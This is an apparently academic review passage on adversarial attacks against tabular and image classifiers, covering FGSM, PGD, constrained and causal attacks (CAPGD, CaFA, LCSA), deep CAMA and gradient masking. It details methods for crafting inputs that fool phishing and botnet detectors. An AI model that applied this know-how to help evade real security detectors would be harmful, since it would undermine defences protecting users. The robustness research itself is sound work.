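FGSM needs only one back-propagation, the backward pass through a network that computes its gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this suits it to tasks that need many adversarial examples, such as adversarial training. PGD needs one back-propagation for every step of every run. Zhou and colleagues gave their PGD baseline 20 steps and five random restarts, or 100 gradient computations per row if no run stops early. In Captum, the random start is off by default, so an evaluator who wants restarts has to turn it on.

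Masking saves almost no computation, because back-propagation normally computes the gradient for all inputs together and the attacker then discards part of it. Propagation adds computation, because each step must run the causal equations forwards to get the new row and backwards to get the gradient. For the clinic, this is a few additions. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, every equation is a small neural network, and there are ten versions of each. The phishing dataset has 63 columns, so each step involves 630 small networks as well as the classifier. They still report running times similar to those of other attacks, not counting the time to learn the causal models, which is done once per dataset.

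When S is small, an evaluator can search a grid instead. With two admissible variables, trying 41 values of each within the budget takes 1,681 predictions and no gradients. This search would find the successful attacks in both the overshooting and the stalling example. It would also work for models without usable gradients, such as decision trees. With ten variables, the same grid would have more than 10¹⁶ points, so PGD becomes necessary again. Zhang and colleagues used both FGSM and PGD when they tested deep CAMA with attacks only on children and co-parents. In all these cases each variable has its own fixed range, so projection only requires clipping. Projection is harder when the permitted change in one variable depends on another.

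## PGD when the permitted changes depend on one another

A loan record contains the amount L, the monthly interest rate R, the number of months T and the monthly instalment I. They obey a formula:

I = L·R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A $10,000 loan repaid over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of $332. If the term and rate stay the same, an attacker who changes the amount must also change the instalment to match. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) includes the instalment formula among ten such rules for Lending Club data. These rules restrict an attack for reasons unrelated to what causes the target.

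### Other grounds for forbidding a change

Most attacks on tabular models restrict changes for one or more of three reasons: the attacker may be unable to edit a column, the altered record may break a domain rule about types, ranges or relations between columns, or the altered record may be too improbable. For example, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) treats 19 columns in the loan data as immutable because the lender controls them. Whether a record passes or fails these three tests does not establish whether its correct answer has changed.

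| Change | Can the attacker make it? | Obeys the rules? | Probable? | True answer sure to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's real income rises | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clinic reading falsified to far above what exposure suggests | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Triage code altered, reading left alone | no, if software computes it | no | no | yes |

A second job raises an applicant's real income and the resulting record looks ordinary, but income affects repayment, so the true answer may change too. Asking for a smaller loan has the same problem, even if the instalment follows the formula, because smaller instalments are easier to pay.

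Domain rules and probability are also easy to confuse. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) treats four hand-written rules for a bank's customer data as ground truth. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35. This is true of 99.8% of the records, but the rule excludes a 40-year-old student, who would be unusual though possible.

Recent evaluation tools still do not account for the causal role of each input. AURORA, which Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, checks that each categorical column has exactly one value and that the record has not moved too far from the original, so a modest rise in real income would pass both checks.

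### Why one step and a clip are not enough

Suppose FGSM raises the loan amount from $10,000 to $11,000 and lowers the instalment from $332 to $300. Both values are within their usual ranges, so clipping each column to its range changes nothing. But at the same rate and term, an $11,000 loan requires an instalment of $365. Clipping can't correct this because it treats each column separately, while the instalment formula confines valid records to a curved surface. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also contrasts images, for which clipping is sufficient, with tables, for which it is not.

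Adding a penalty for broken rules to the loss does not help FGSM. The original record obeys every rule, so its penalty is zero. The penalty's gradient there is also zero unless the record is exactly at the limit of an inequality (for an equality, software normally sets the gradient to zero). FGSM uses only the gradient at the original record, so it takes the same step as it would without the penalty. PGD computes further gradients once the record has begun to break rules, so its later steps can reduce the violations.

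Running ordinary PGD and then fixing the result also works badly. On the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues found that PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of records, but every altered record broke a rule. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. It found one in 2.4% of cases, and none of these fooled the network. On network traffic from the CTU dataset, where the task is to detect machines under a hacker's control, PGD fooled the network every time but produced no valid records. After the solver ran, every record was valid, but none fooled the network.

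### Penalties and repairs

Simonetto and colleagues therefore put the rules into the attack itself. Their constrained PGD, or CPGD, looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, rule).

Each penalty measures how far a record is from obeying a rule. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|. If two rules must both hold, their penalties are added; if either is enough, the smaller penalty counts. For example, a Lending Club loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. The penalty is

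min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total).

A record with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. CPGD produced valid, successful attacks on 9.85% of the loan records but on none of the CTU records.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected that CPGD's fixed schedule of step sizes was part of the problem. Their version, CAPGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks at intervals whether to halve them. It does so if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped rising. It also carries part of each step's movement into the next, and runs from both the original record and a random starting point.

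Equalities also need a repair, because gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across the point where the two sides match. After every step, CAPGD sets the left-hand side of each broken equality to the value of the right-hand side. For the loan formula as written above, it recomputes the instalment.

This repair gives the same result as propagation when the variable on the left-hand side is the effect, as the instalment is here. If someone rearranged the formula to put the loan amount on the left, the repair would instead change the amount to fit the instalment. Unlike a structural equation, a domain rule doesn't specify which variable responds to the other, so the repair depends on how the rule is written.

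The changes made a large difference on URL, a dataset for detecting phishing addresses. A TabTransformer, a neural network designed for tables, was 93.6% accurate before any attack, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Without the adaptive steps, its accuracy under CAPGD was 34.6%. Removing the repair made no difference on URL, probably because the dataset's rules are mostly inequalities and if-then rules, whose violations the repair does not fix. On the loan data, another network was 30.4% accurate under CAPGD without the repair and 6.3% with it.

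CAPGD had no effect on any of five networks trained on the CTU data. Two of the 360 rules, which together involve 90 columns, each require the sum of some columns to equal the sum of others, and either rule alone was enough to stop the attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy also built CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then tries a slower genetic search, MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD failed. CAA reduced one network's accuracy on the CTU data from 96.1% to zero, so that network had looked robust only because CAPGD could not satisfy the rules.

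### Rules mined from data

CPGD and CAPGD need hand-written rules, but Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, CaFA, learns many of its rules from the data. It works in three stages.

1. An algorithm searches the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur together.
2. TabPGD, a version of PGD, perturbs the record. It scales each step to the column's range, rounds whole numbers and chooses a single category for each categorical column.
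3. A constraint solver projects the result onto the mined rules. It keeps most columns fixed and frees as few as it can.

One of their examples is a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, figures that are possible separately but not together.

The solver succeeds more often after an attack that makes few, small changes than after ordinary PGD. In a test on phishing data with a simpler type of mined rule, 77.7% of TabPGD's records fooled the network and obeyed the rules before projection, and 87.6% did afterwards. For a tuned version of ordinary PGD, the figures were 3.3% and 67.1%.

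On the bank data, a set of 5,000 mined rules caught 75.1% of the violations that Ben-Tov and colleagues planted, but also rejected 11.7% of genuine test records. They then tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages according to the attack's instructions, and up to about 55% of them evaded the detector. The mined rules gave no improvement over limiting how many columns changed. The rules ruled out addresses with more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between types of link.

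The solver prioritizes freeing the columns that the rules constrain least, regardless of their causal role. To make the attack causally valid, the evaluator would also have to prevent the solver from changing anything outside S.

### Learning the dependencies as a causal model

The attack by Zhou and colleagues, called LCSA, uses its ten learned causal models in place of separate rules. Each model comes from a different random resample of the data. A matrix W holds the strengths of the arrows. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the arrows and a penalty on loops,

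−log det(I − W∘W),

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. With two columns and arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, the determinant is 1 − a²b². The penalty is then zero only if at least one of the arrows is missing. After training, LCSA keeps the strongest 10% of the arrows.

The attacker makes a direct change νⱼ to each column j, and the "ripple" equation adds the effects of changes to its parents:

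δⱼ = νⱼ + average over models of [fⱼ(new parents) − fⱼ(old parents)].

Here fⱼ is a model's prediction of column j from its parents. Apart from the averaging, this is the earlier additive-noise formula plus a direct shift. For categorical columns, LCSA uses probabilities during the search and picks the most probable category at the end.

A second restriction keeps the altered record plausible. For numerical columns, LCSA scores a record by

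V(x) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − fⱼ(parents))² / (2σⱼ²),

averaged over the ten models, where σⱼ² is the variance of the model's usual error for column j. Categorical columns contribute the negative log of the probability that the model gives them. A higher score means a less likely record. The attack must satisfy

V(x + δ) − V(x) ≤ γ,

where γ is the likelihood budget. In the main tests, γ is the median score in the training data, so a record that starts at the median can end with twice that score.

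The ripple makes this budget easier to meet. Suppose there is one model and column j starts with an error of rⱼ = xⱼ − fⱼ(parents). When its parents change, the ripple moves xⱼ and fⱼ by the same amount, so only the direct change νⱼ alters the error, which becomes rⱼ + νⱼ. The downstream effects of direct changes therefore don't affect the score.

To enforce the budget, LCSA uses a method called the augmented Lagrangian. Let ψ be the amount by which the increase in V exceeds γ. The attack maximises

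L − λψ − (ρ/2)·max(0, ψ)²,

and after each step updates the weight λ to max(0, λ + ρψ). With ρ = 0.5, as in the experiments, an excess of 0.4 adds 0.2 to λ at every step, so the pressure grows until the attack returns to the budget. The first four of the 20 steps ignore the likelihood budget, which lets the attack look for promising directions. When Zhou and colleagues used a penalty with a fixed weight instead, the share of URL records within the budget fell from 98.5% to 71.2%.

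LCSA also applies an ordinary norm budget to the whole record after changes have propagated to downstream variables, which can undo some of those downstream changes. If a change to a parent should raise its child by 0.6 but the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5, clipping leaves the child 0.1 below the value the causal model implies.

### Results

Zhou and colleagues compared LCSA with other attacks on five real datasets and on synthetic data with known equations. The table gives results for a TabTransformer on the URL dataset and for a synthetic chain of causes, both with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Structural error is the mean squared difference between the altered values and the values the true equations give.

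| Attack | Accuracy left on URL | Accuracy left on chain | Structural error on chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.7% | 12.5% | 1.42 |
| CaFA | 17.2% | 18.7% | 0.80 |
| CAPGD | 11.3% | 8.3% | 1.59 |
| LCSA | 2.1% | 13.9% | 0.14 |

The TabTransformer's accuracy on URL was 93.6% before the attacks. LCSA lowered it the most, as it did in 45 of the 50 comparisons on real data. On the chain, CAPGD lowered accuracy more than LCSA did, but its structural error was 11 times as large.

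An anomaly detector also flagged a smaller share of LCSA's successful attacks on URL, 19.4% compared with 61.4% for CAPGD. Attacks computed on one neural network also cut the accuracy of XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, from 97.4% to 32.4% on URL.

But a record can be probable under the learned models and still be impossible. LCSA's records broke explicit domain rules 4.1% of the time on URL, 22.6% on the loan data and 51.5% on CTU. The attack's final check covers only the classifier's error and the likelihood budget, so some of its successes may be impossible records. The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for the tightest budgets on URL, 25.4% in the main text and 62.1% in the heat map.

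### Wrong and missing arrows

Zhou and colleagues tested how much LCSA depends on an accurate causal model by removing arrows from the models learned for their synthetic data and adding noise to the equations. In one dataset, x1 causes x2 and x3, and x3 causes x4. LCSA reduced the classifier's accuracy to 16.7% with the intact model and to 29.5% with 40% of the arrows removed. Noise seriously weakened the attack only above a scale of 0.4, more than three times the error they estimated for their real models. The dataset whose variables form a chain was more sensitive to missing arrows, because each missing arrow cuts off every variable further down.

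Reversing arrows in the causal model for the first dataset raised the structural error to 9.2, compared with 0.08 for the unaltered models and 1.92 for plain PGD, but the classifier's accuracy under attack stayed below 35%. Zhou and colleagues take the low accuracy as evidence that LCSA "does not demand a flawless SCM" (structural causal model). This is true if the only aim is to fool the classifier. But an attack with wrong arrows can produce less realistic records than one with no causal model, and its likelihood check may not detect this because it relies on the same arrows. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a high success rate as a sign that the learned graph is correct.

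### Has the right answer changed?

The main objection to LCSA as a test of robustness is that its causal models include only the inputs, not the label. The attack may therefore change inputs that cause the label, while the evaluator still scores the prediction against the original label.

On the synthetic chain, a perturbation can change the correct label. Ignoring noise, the equations are x2 = 2·x1 and x3 = x2 + 0.5·x1, and the label is 1 if x3 + log(x2 + 1) ≤ 1. When x1 = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.84 and the label is 1. Raising x1 to 0.3 and recomputing x2 and x3 increases the left-hand side to 1.22, so the correct label becomes 0. The test counts an error if the classifier correctly switches to 0.

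The label changes at about x1 = 0.24, and x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can move x1 by up to 1. That is enough to change the true label of any record with x1 below about 1.24, which is 62% of them. Even a perfect classifier would score only 38% against the original labels. LCSA reduced the trained classifier's accuracy to 9.5% under this budget, so much of the apparent damage could be correct responses to changed labels.

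A likelihood budget can even rule out a valid attack while allowing a change that causes no error. The clinic's patient has exposure 2, offset 1, severity 2 and reading 3. If exposure really falls to 1, the reading falls to 2 and V drops by 1.5, because the record becomes more typical. The model's prediction and the true severity both fall from 2 to 1, so the model makes no error. If someone instead falsifies the reading as 2, the prediction falls to 1.5 while severity stays at 2, which is a real error. But V rises by 0.25, because the reading no longer fits the exposure. Any γ below 0.25 would therefore forbid the falsified reading, which is the valid attack, and allow the real change in exposure.

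Zhou and colleagues do not answer this objection in the main text or the nine appendices. They could reply that the columns are only records, which an attacker can falsify without changing the facts, but this does not fit the ripple, because a falsified entry changes other columns only if software computes them from it.

How much the objection matters depends on the dataset. A phishing page with a shorter address is still a phishing page, so the URL results may largely hold. The objection is more serious for the loan data and the intensive-care survival data, another of the five datasets, because real changes to income or blood pressure can alter the outcome. It also applies to adversarial training, after which the TabTransformer kept 88.9% accuracy under LCSA on URL. Where an attack changes the true label, training on the old one would teach a model to ignore changes that matter.

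An evaluator could set νⱼ to zero for every column outside S, so that the attacker directly changes only admissible variables. This requires knowing how the columns relate to the label, and the label should also be included when the causal model is learned. Otherwise, the learned model may include one effect of the label as a cause of another. Suppose the clinic adds a second instrument with no offset, whose reading is severity plus independent noise. The best prediction of this reading from the other inputs is the predicted severity, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3. A causal model learned without severity might therefore contain an arrow from the first reading to the second. When an attacker falsifies the first reading by 1, the ripple would then raise the second by 0.5, although the second instrument's actual reading would not change.

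## The deep CAMA experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of their causal definition of a valid attack in the paper that proposed it. They used FGSM and PGD to attack their own classifier, deep CAMA ("causal manipulation augmented model"), perturbing only the variables the definition allows.

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier. It models how each class produces its inputs, then predicts the class that best explains the inputs it is given. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier instead maps the inputs straight to a class.

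### How deep CAMA classifies a case

In the image version, the class Y, the manipulable causes M and the remaining causes Z together produce the image X:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y)·p(z)·p(m)·p(x | y, z, m).

The data do not include values for M or Z, so both are latent variables, lists of numbers that the model infers from the image. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues used 64 numbers for Z and 32 for M. The model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which a decoder network generates an image from y, z and m, and encoder networks infer plausible values of z and m from the image.

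Training, rather than the formula, makes M represent shifts and Z represent handwriting. Zhang and colleagues fix m at zero for clean images, so Z has to account for all the variation within a class. If they also have manipulated training images, the encoder infers m for those. They need to know which images are clean, but not how the others were manipulated.

To classify a new image, the model does the following:

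1. It draws one sample of m from the image alone.
2. It draws several samples of z for each possible class.
3. It scores each class by adding up p(x | y, z, m)·p(y)·p(z) / q(z | x, y, m) over the samples, where q is the encoder's distribution for z.
4. It divides each score by the total to get the class probabilities.

This is Bayes' rule with random estimates in place of exact probabilities, so classifying the same image twice can give different answers.

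Deep CAMA can also adapt to unlabeled test data, which Zhang and colleagues call fine-tuning. They adjust only the networks that handle M to make the test inputs more probable under the model, and they sum over all the classes because the true one is unknown. The networks for Y and Z stay fixed, since a manipulation should not change how the class and the other causes affect the image.

In the clinic example's equations, reading minus offset minus exposure equals u_y + u2, which averages zero over many patients. If someone adds 1 to every reading, the average becomes 1. The clinic can notice this from unlabelled data, without knowing anyone's severity. Subtracting 1 from each reading then brings its mean squared error back from 0.75 to 0.5.

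A gradient attack is harder to undo because it raises some readings and lowers others. If each reading moves by 1, the average stays at zero and only the variance grows, from 2 to 3. A clinic that attributed the extra variance to a noisier instrument would give the reading less weight. Its error would fall from 1.31 to 1.04, or to 1.06 if the attacker recomputed the attack for the new weights. Both are still about double the error without an attack.

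### Restricted FGSM and PGD on a table

For tabular data, deep CAMA treats the target's parents, children and co-parents separately, and M and Z affect only the children. Zhang and colleagues were not aware of any real dataset with a known causal graph, so they generated their own, with five classes and 20 input columns.

| Role | Columns | Source of the values | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
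| Parents | 5 | normal distribution | no |
| Co-parents | 5 | normal distribution | yes |
| Children | 10 | quadratic function of class and co-parents, plus noise | yes |

The parents determine the class, apart from noise. The 1,000 cases were split into 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. For every model, FGSM and PGD could change only the 15 children and co-parents.

Deep CAMA was clearly more accurate than an ordinary neural network under both attacks. Fine-tuning improved it further and kept accuracy high on clean cases. The paper plots these results for budgets from 0 to 0.5 but gives no table of accuracies. With 500 test cases, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so small gaps between the curves may be due to chance.

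The attacks used the CleverHans software library, but the text omits much of what someone would need to repeat the test: the norm, the number and size of the PGD steps, the starting point, and how the attacks handled the model's random sampling.

It also does not state whether the children responded when an attack changed their co-parents. This matters less than it might because both groups are in S and neither causes a parent, so a masked attack on all 15 columns gives the same rows as a joint intervention on them. But if the children did respond, their values could have changed by more than the nominal budget.

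Fine-tuning used the whole attacked test set, so deep CAMA had all 500 altered rows, without labels, before it classified any of them. A clinic that diagnoses patients as they arrive would not have all their data in advance. The attacker seems to have had no chance to respond to the fine-tuning. For a similar test on photographs, Zhang and colleagues describe measuring accuracy on the adversarial examples "before and after finetuning", which suggests that they computed the attack only once.

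Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a classifier that uses only the five parents, which would have been a revealing comparison. No permitted attack can change its inputs, so its accuracy would be the same at every budget. In the clinic example, predicting severity from exposure alone gives a mean squared error of 1 with or without an attack. The full model's error is 0.5 on clean data and 1.31 when an attacker may move the reading by 1. Some of deep CAMA's advantage may come simply from relying more on the parents than the ordinary network does.

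The two models also differed in size. The layer widths in the appendix imply about 3,000 parameters for the ordinary network and more than 3 million for deep CAMA. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues tried a larger ordinary network and found that it generalised no better to unseen shifts. They report no such check for the table.

### Shifted columns and wrong graphs

Zhang and colleagues also shifted columns by the same amount in every row, as might happen if patients applied different standards to a pain scale. Deep CAMA held up much better than the ordinary network, which had trouble when the co-parents were shifted. It was also much more robust when they shifted only the children, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped again, as expected for a change that is the same in every row.

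All these results assume that the model has the right graph. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues built versions of deep CAMA that treated some children as co-parents. Accuracy fell, but the model was still more accurate than the ordinary network when the mistake was not too severe. In a harder test, they swapped children with co-parents. Swapping one pair made little difference, but robustness fell significantly as they swapped more.

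The clinic example shows how such a mistake can increase prediction error. Suppose a second instrument measures severity with independent noise of variance 1 and no offset. A model that treats this second reading as a co-parent uses it only to predict the first reading. The second reading doesn't help with that once severity is known, so the model ignores it. The mean squared error is then 0.5, when it could have been 0.33.

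These tests don't cover a more serious mistake, listing a parent as a child in the graph, which would make the attack itself invalid. Confusing children with co-parents changes the model but not the attack, because both are admissible.

### Images

In their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues first tested shifts that leave the digit recognisable. Training an ordinary network on vertically shifted MNIST digits made it worse at classifying horizontally shifted ones. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical shifts. Fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images was enough to give it a clear lead. Fine-tuning on shifts in one direction did not reduce accuracy on shifts in the other.

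They also trained a version on both clean and shifted digits, and in that version each latent variable captured what it was meant to. When they gave the model a shifted digit and set m to zero, it redrew the same digit in the centre of the image.

They then ran FGSM and PGD on every pixel, although they had warned that these attacks might not be valid under their definition. On MNIST, deep CAMA trained only on clean digits was significantly more robust than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. The budgets went up to 0.5, which on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1 lets an attacker turn the whole image a uniform grey. A classifier can therefore beat chance at that budget only if the attack is weak.

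For photographs, Zhang and colleagues used only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because fully generative classifiers based on VAEs classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly when all ten were used. On the two classes, deep CAMA's clean accuracy was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for a standard convolutional network. Deep CAMA did significantly better under attack, even before fine-tuning. Some of that lead could come from its training, which included images with random noise added. The paper mentions no such training for the standard network.

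Fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points on these photographs, but it failed against PGD with ε = 0.2. That ε is more than six times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, so the failure is less serious than it sounds.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS accepted Zhang and colleagues' paper in 2020 after mixed reviews. The meta-reviewer judged that its merits outweighed its problems, but called the causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and argued that the paper could drop the causal notions altogether, since do-calculus on such a simple graph amounts to ordinary conditioning and the model never computes a counterfactual. One of the four reviewers similarly described the image version of the model as a conditional VAE with its latent variable split in two, and doubted that robustness required the split.

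The paper itself concedes the mathematical point. Nothing causes M in the model's graph, so

p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = p(x, y | m = 0).

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also defend the design by arguing that the split between M and Z determines which networks to fine-tune, and that the version for tabular data models the whole Markov blanket, unlike the earlier VAE models.

The reviewers have the stronger argument about the image classifier. The graph matters mainly in the tabular test, where it determines which 15 columns an attacker may change. Conditioning cannot replace the graph there, because data alone may not distinguish a cause of the target from an effect, and the choice of columns matters whichever model is attacked.

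The graph's contribution within the tabular model is less certain, because an ordinary network that gave the exact class probabilities would be just as robust to changed co-parents. The wrong-graph tests show that a wrong graph makes a generative model perform worse. Testing whether the right graph helps would require comparing deep CAMA with a model of similar size that uses no graph.

The reviewers also wanted stronger baselines. Zhang and colleagues responded with two other latent-variable models, a conditional VAE and a deep variational information bottleneck. Both did much worse than deep CAMA under PGD but came close to it on vertical shifts. The reviewer who had asked for them was not persuaded and suggested fine-tuning these models too, but the published appendix doesn't include that comparison. The meta-review had also asked for comparisons with existing defences, such as Parseval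 networks, and the paper contains none. Another reviewer considered the fine-tuning novel but described deep CAMA's robustness to attacks as "still far from the best defenses".

The meta-reviewer thought that deep CAMA might look robust only because its clean accuracy was low, and pointed out that its accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 was below 50% even without an attack. The test on aeroplanes and frogs partly answers this concern, because deep CAMA was less accurate than the standard network on clean images there but more accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a better generative model of photographs would make deep CAMA more robust.

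The meta-reviewer's question about how much the predictions depend on random sampling went unanswered. The paper specifies one sample of m but doesn't give the number of samples of z, and it reports no repeated runs. Deep CAMA builds on the "deep Bayes" classifier from *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), which also uses a VAE and random samples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the deep Bayes classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time by chance, and they cut its accuracy below 5% with an attack designed for it. The attack does not carry over directly to Deep CAMA, because it targeted a component that predicts the label from the latent variable, and Deep CAMA has no such component.

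### Later generative classifiers

Deep CAMA's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has tested some of the ideas behind it. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, compared Deep CAMA with three other causal networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked all the pixels with seven white-box methods, including FGSM and PGD. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent each model's signal for the class is from its signal for everything else. Deep CAMA had the highest average score, 0.917, and the lowest was 0.132.

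Independence and robustness had a correlation of 0.82 across models and datasets. This supports the idea of separating the causes of an image, but less strongly than a correlation that high normally would. The independence score depended mostly on the model and little on the dataset, so the correlation rests largely on four designs, which differ in other ways. For instance, two use adversarial training. Ness and colleagues also measured robustness by the drop in accuracy under attack, so a model with low clean accuracy can appear more robust because its accuracy has less room to fall.

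Later work supports the conjecture about better generative models. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also uses Bayes' rule to classify images, but with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The classifier first adjusts the image to make it more probable under the model. It then adds noise to the image, predicts that noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest prediction error.

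Chen and colleagues' classifier kept 75.67% accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes under attacks with ε = 8/255, which was 4.77 points more than the best adversarially trained model at the time. It does not separate manipulable causes from the rest, so a generative classifier can evidently be robust without the split that the NeurIPS reviewer questioned. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) provides provable robustness guarantees for this type of classifier.

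Computation is still the main obstacle. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that it grows with the number of classes, which makes these classifiers hard to deploy or even to test fully on ImageNet. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time, because attacks designed for them often succeed, and its competitive models all use adversarial training. Deep CAMA would be excluded on both grounds, since it samples its latent variables and fine-tunes on the test data.

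## What accuracy under a restricted attack shows

A classifier that gets 90% of clean cases right and 85% right under masked PGD may be robust. The small drop could also mean that PGD missed most of the errors, that the model makes little use of the inputs in S, or that the graph used to determine S is wrong. An evaluator can test each of these explanations separately.

### Why the score is an upper bound

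The permitted set P(x) contains every row that a valid attack within the budget could produce from x. Ideal robust accuracy is the share of test cases for which the model classifies every row in P(x) correctly. An attack tries only some of those rows, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the ideal figure, as it is for norm-bounded attacks. For a model that predicts a number, the measured error is at most the worst-case error.

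An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a case as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 55%, the combined accuracy is at most 55%, and it could be as low as 15% if the two attacks succeed on entirely different cases.

The bound can be very loose. For example, the TabTransformer's accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD but 10.9% under CAPGD. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD was weak because it used fixed step sizes, never checked the rules between steps, and always started from the original record.

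The argument also assumes that every attacked row belongs to P(x). This assumption can fail if the graph is wrong or a domain rule is broken, and the score may then be too low.

### Masked gradients

Suppose the clinic's software rounds the reading to a whole number before the model uses it. The prediction then changes in jumps, and its slope with respect to the reading is zero between jumps. FGSM and PGD therefore leave the reading unchanged, and the score stays the same at every budget, as it would if the model ignored the reading. Yet changing a reading from 2.4 to 2.6 raises the prediction by 0.5.

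This is gradient masking, in which a model still makes errors but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, each claiming white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. For steps such as rounding, the attack computes the prediction as usual but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. In the clinic, it could treat the rounded reading as equal to the original, which restores the slope of 0.5.

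Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success on every case.

The last two signs can be misleading when the attack is restricted. If a model uses only exposure, an unlimited attack on the reading will never change its predictions, even when nothing is wrong with the attack.

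FGSM should not beat PGD, because PGD has the same information and can change direction between steps. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck at a local minimum of the classifier's margin. For example, suppose one variable may rise by up to 0.5. The margin starts at 0.2, falls to 0.1 when the variable has risen by 0.1, climbs to 0.3 at 0.2, and then falls steadily to −0.1 at 0.5. PGD with small steps settles near 0.1, where the classifier is still right, while FGSM goes straight to 0.5 and succeeds. On a few rows this is harmless if the evaluator keeps the better of the two results. If it happens across the whole test set, a better search would probably lower the accuracy further.

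The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers now treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with masked gradients do not show the signs. They are particularly concerned with defences that add random noise to the network.

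*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) still treats FGSM's weakness as confirmation that its defence does not mask gradients. It also reports better evidence from an attack designed to account for the defence's random sampling. That attack was stronger than ordinary PGD in most of the results but slightly weaker on one of the three datasets. Since it used more information than ordinary PGD, it probably missed the worst case on that dataset.

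### Models that sample

Deep CAMA draws random latent variables each time it classifies a case, so its gradient also changes from one draw to the next. A gradient from a single draw describes only one random version of the model. The attacker needs the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n)·Σ ∇f_rᵢ(x),

where r₁ to r_n are independent draws.

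Suppose the gradient for the reading averages 0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is Gaussian, a single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of 10 draws 74% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time. PGD partly makes up for noisy gradients because it takes a new draw at every step, while FGSM takes only one step.

Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of averaging to attack the deep Bayes classifier. Their first attempts, with more PGD steps and more samples, failed. They then examined the four terms that the classifier adds to score each class and found that only the label-prediction term differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 latent samples instead of the classifier's usual 10, cut accuracy to below 5%.

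An attack designed for a particular defence is called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all had already been tested with some form of adaptive attack. They conclude that no single attack would have broken every defence and that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. To attack deep CAMA adaptively, an attacker would have to average over the model's latent samples and recompute the attack after fine-tuning. Ness and colleagues used standard attacks of at most 40 steps, and the settings they list do not include averaging over latent samples. The average accuracy of 81.8% they report on attacked MNIST images may therefore be too high.

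Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. If a model misclassifies an unaltered case 5% of the time, it has a 92% chance of misclassifying that case at least once in 50 tries. An evaluator who runs many restarts should therefore classify each final row again with new random draws. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure for both deterministic and random models.

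### Random noise as a control

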